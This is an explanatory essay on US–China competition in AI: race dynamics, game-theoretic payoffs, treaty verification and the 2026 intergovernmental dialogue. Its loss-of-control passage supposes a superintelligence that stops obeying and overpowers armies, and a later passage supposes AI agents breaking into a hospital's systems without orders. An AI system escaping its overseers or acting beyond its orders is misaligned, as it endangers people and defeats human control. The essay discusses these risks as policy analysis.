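For this reason, some analysts think it's a mistake to focus on which of the two should lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions used to argue for a race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous because the winner has to get past three dangers in turn.

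The first danger is war. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy has a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finishes its AI project, perhaps in a limited strike that it hopes won't escalate. The United States could avoid this danger if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States wouldn't need to race. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard with one so large. The rival might also hold off if it believed it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spend time on safety without risking defeat. Espionage makes the problem worse, because America gains little by developing the models first if China can steal them, while preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

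The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. But a sudden jump also gives researchers the least time to check whether their control methods still work on the new system. A superintelligence that could overpower every army would also be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying.

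If the project survives both of these, the few people in charge have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. They might then end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. A secret, hurried project would leave little time to prevent this.

This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give complete dominance. It is weaker against Anthropic, which has recently said that "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, and that the United States and China are in a continuing contest over the quality of AI, its adoption at home, its spread abroad and political stability. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. If the advantage comes gradually, a rival has less reason to attack. But a lead of a few months also matters less, so it justifies less risk.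 Anthropic can still argue that years of Chinese leadership would spread repression, even if China never dominated the world.

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence. They also doubt that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy and strict technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and China isn't openly talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". America's willingness to sell China H200 chips suggests that it hasn't consistently been racing either. They fear that Beijing could come to believe the story and start racing because it thinks it has to compete.

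Public behaviour is limited evidence here, since a government with a secret project would try to look as if it had none. China openly wants to lead the world in AI. But the dangers that Rendall and his co-authors describe come mostly from rushing to build a superintelligence, which is different from wanting the best factories and robots.

Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States build a healthy lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. They say he has to assume that China won't attack before America finishes, and that America could then frighten China into accepting a safety agreement or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. He also has to assume that American leaders would care enough about safety to use the lead this way. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that companies might, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration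 has shown little concern about alignment.

Someone who greatly fears a Chinese lead can still agree with them. Under the first set of assumed numbers, if racing gives the United States an 80% chance of leading and China 20%, the expected value is 0.56. An agreement that made each country equally likely to lead but cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 5% would raise the value slightly, to 0.57, even though the United States had given up most of its advantage. If the agreement cut the risk only to 10%, the value would be 0.54 and racing would be better. Any chance that racing would lead to war would further favour the agreement.

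### When each side would hold back

The usual reply is that both countries might prefer an agreement but neither could risk keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

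In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then better when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means that p only has to be above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, p would have to be above 50%. If it were worth 12, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma and holding back would never be the better choice. People who expect the winner to control its superintelligence and stay democratic will choose a high number, while those who expect it to lose control, start a war or become a dictatorship will choose a low one.

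Another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards being at China's mercy as no better than human extinction, so it goes ahead. To stop, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence. If racing also brought risks of war and dictatorship that raised the total danger to 40%, being 60% sure would be enough.

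A government that cares only about its own survival may reasonably treat Chinese dominance as equal to extinction. But most people outside the two countries would surely rather live under Chinese leadership than die, so they should want the United States to stop at a lower level of confidence than it would choose for itself.

### What each side could check

Governments have made fewer arms control treaties than one might expect, given how much they could save. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute this to the need for inspections. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also learn things that would help to defeat it in a war. The problem is worst when the forbidden technology looks like a permitted one and when the country uses it in many parts of its army and economy.

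A treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but Katzke and Futerman think one limited to superintelligence could work. Building a superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and governments could keep these centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices in the chips could provide further checks.

This distinction was easier to draw in 2024. In 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to programmers, hospitals and armies, and each new model is both a product and a step towards a more powerful one. A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether it is serving customers or training the next model. Katzke and Futerman concede that training across scattered sites or with much less computing power would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms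 will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore delay superintelligence by some years without preventing it, though Amodei thinks even one or two years could be very valuable.

Amodei proposes that each AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes work alongside government supervisors in this way. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally. Amodei then wants companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits, which may need legal help from their governments. After that, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he warns that it would be difficult to check whether those authoritarian governments comply. Evaluators in Beijing would also find it harder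 to speak out than those in California.

Some cooperation needs no inspections. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could publish a similar discovery about AI even if its rival gave nothing in return. But a method for making AI obedient may also make it more useful to an army or a secret police force. On the numbers assumed above, sharing such a method would still be worthwhile, since even unaccountable rule is better than loss of control.

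### Whether an agreement needs an American lead

Anthropic expects safety talks to go better if America is well ahead, and says that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian governments. On this view, chip controls are a way to get a better agreement later.

Chris McGuire, a former official on America's National Security Council, thinks talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a larger American lead could also make China more suspicious, because a country that is far behind may fear that an agreement would keep it there permanently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)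 reported.

Nuclear history doesn't settle whether a lead helps a country reach arms agreements. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the system was in place. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty that eliminated that whole class of weapon on both sides and let each side inspect the other's bases. America had bargaining strength then, but it was also offering to give up missiles that the Soviet Union feared. A demand that China stay behind in AI forever would offer China much less.

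### The US–China dialogue in late 2026

The first formal talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to American export controls. But that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks.

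The American and Chinese governments became more interested in AI talks after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed them. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep models like Mythos away from non-state actors. In September the two sides agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

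The warning channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without orders, Beijing might think Washington had attacked it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to report to each other. Companies would also have to detect incidents quickly, because a government can't warn its rival about an attack that the company responsible hasn't noticed, as happened at first with OpenAI and Hugging Face.

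In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could become the kind of shared safety research that Rendall and his co-authors favour, if the exchanges include methods the receiving side doesn't already have.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must be involved before any major military operation begins, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi spoke more generally in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), saying the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The military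 promise would be hard to check, and an officer who approves whatever the software recommends might satisfy it. It is still better than no shared rule, because each side can now complain if the other openly breaks it.

None of this limits how powerful an AI either country may build. In June the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement, and there was still little sign of one in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

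The American government is therefore trying to negotiate with China and widen its lead at the same time, much as Anthropic recommends. By Anthropic's reasoning, the restrictions should make China more willing to bargain, but by Katzke and Futerman's, they are more likely to convince Beijing that the United States won't hold back, which in a trust dilemma would give China a reason to race. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027.
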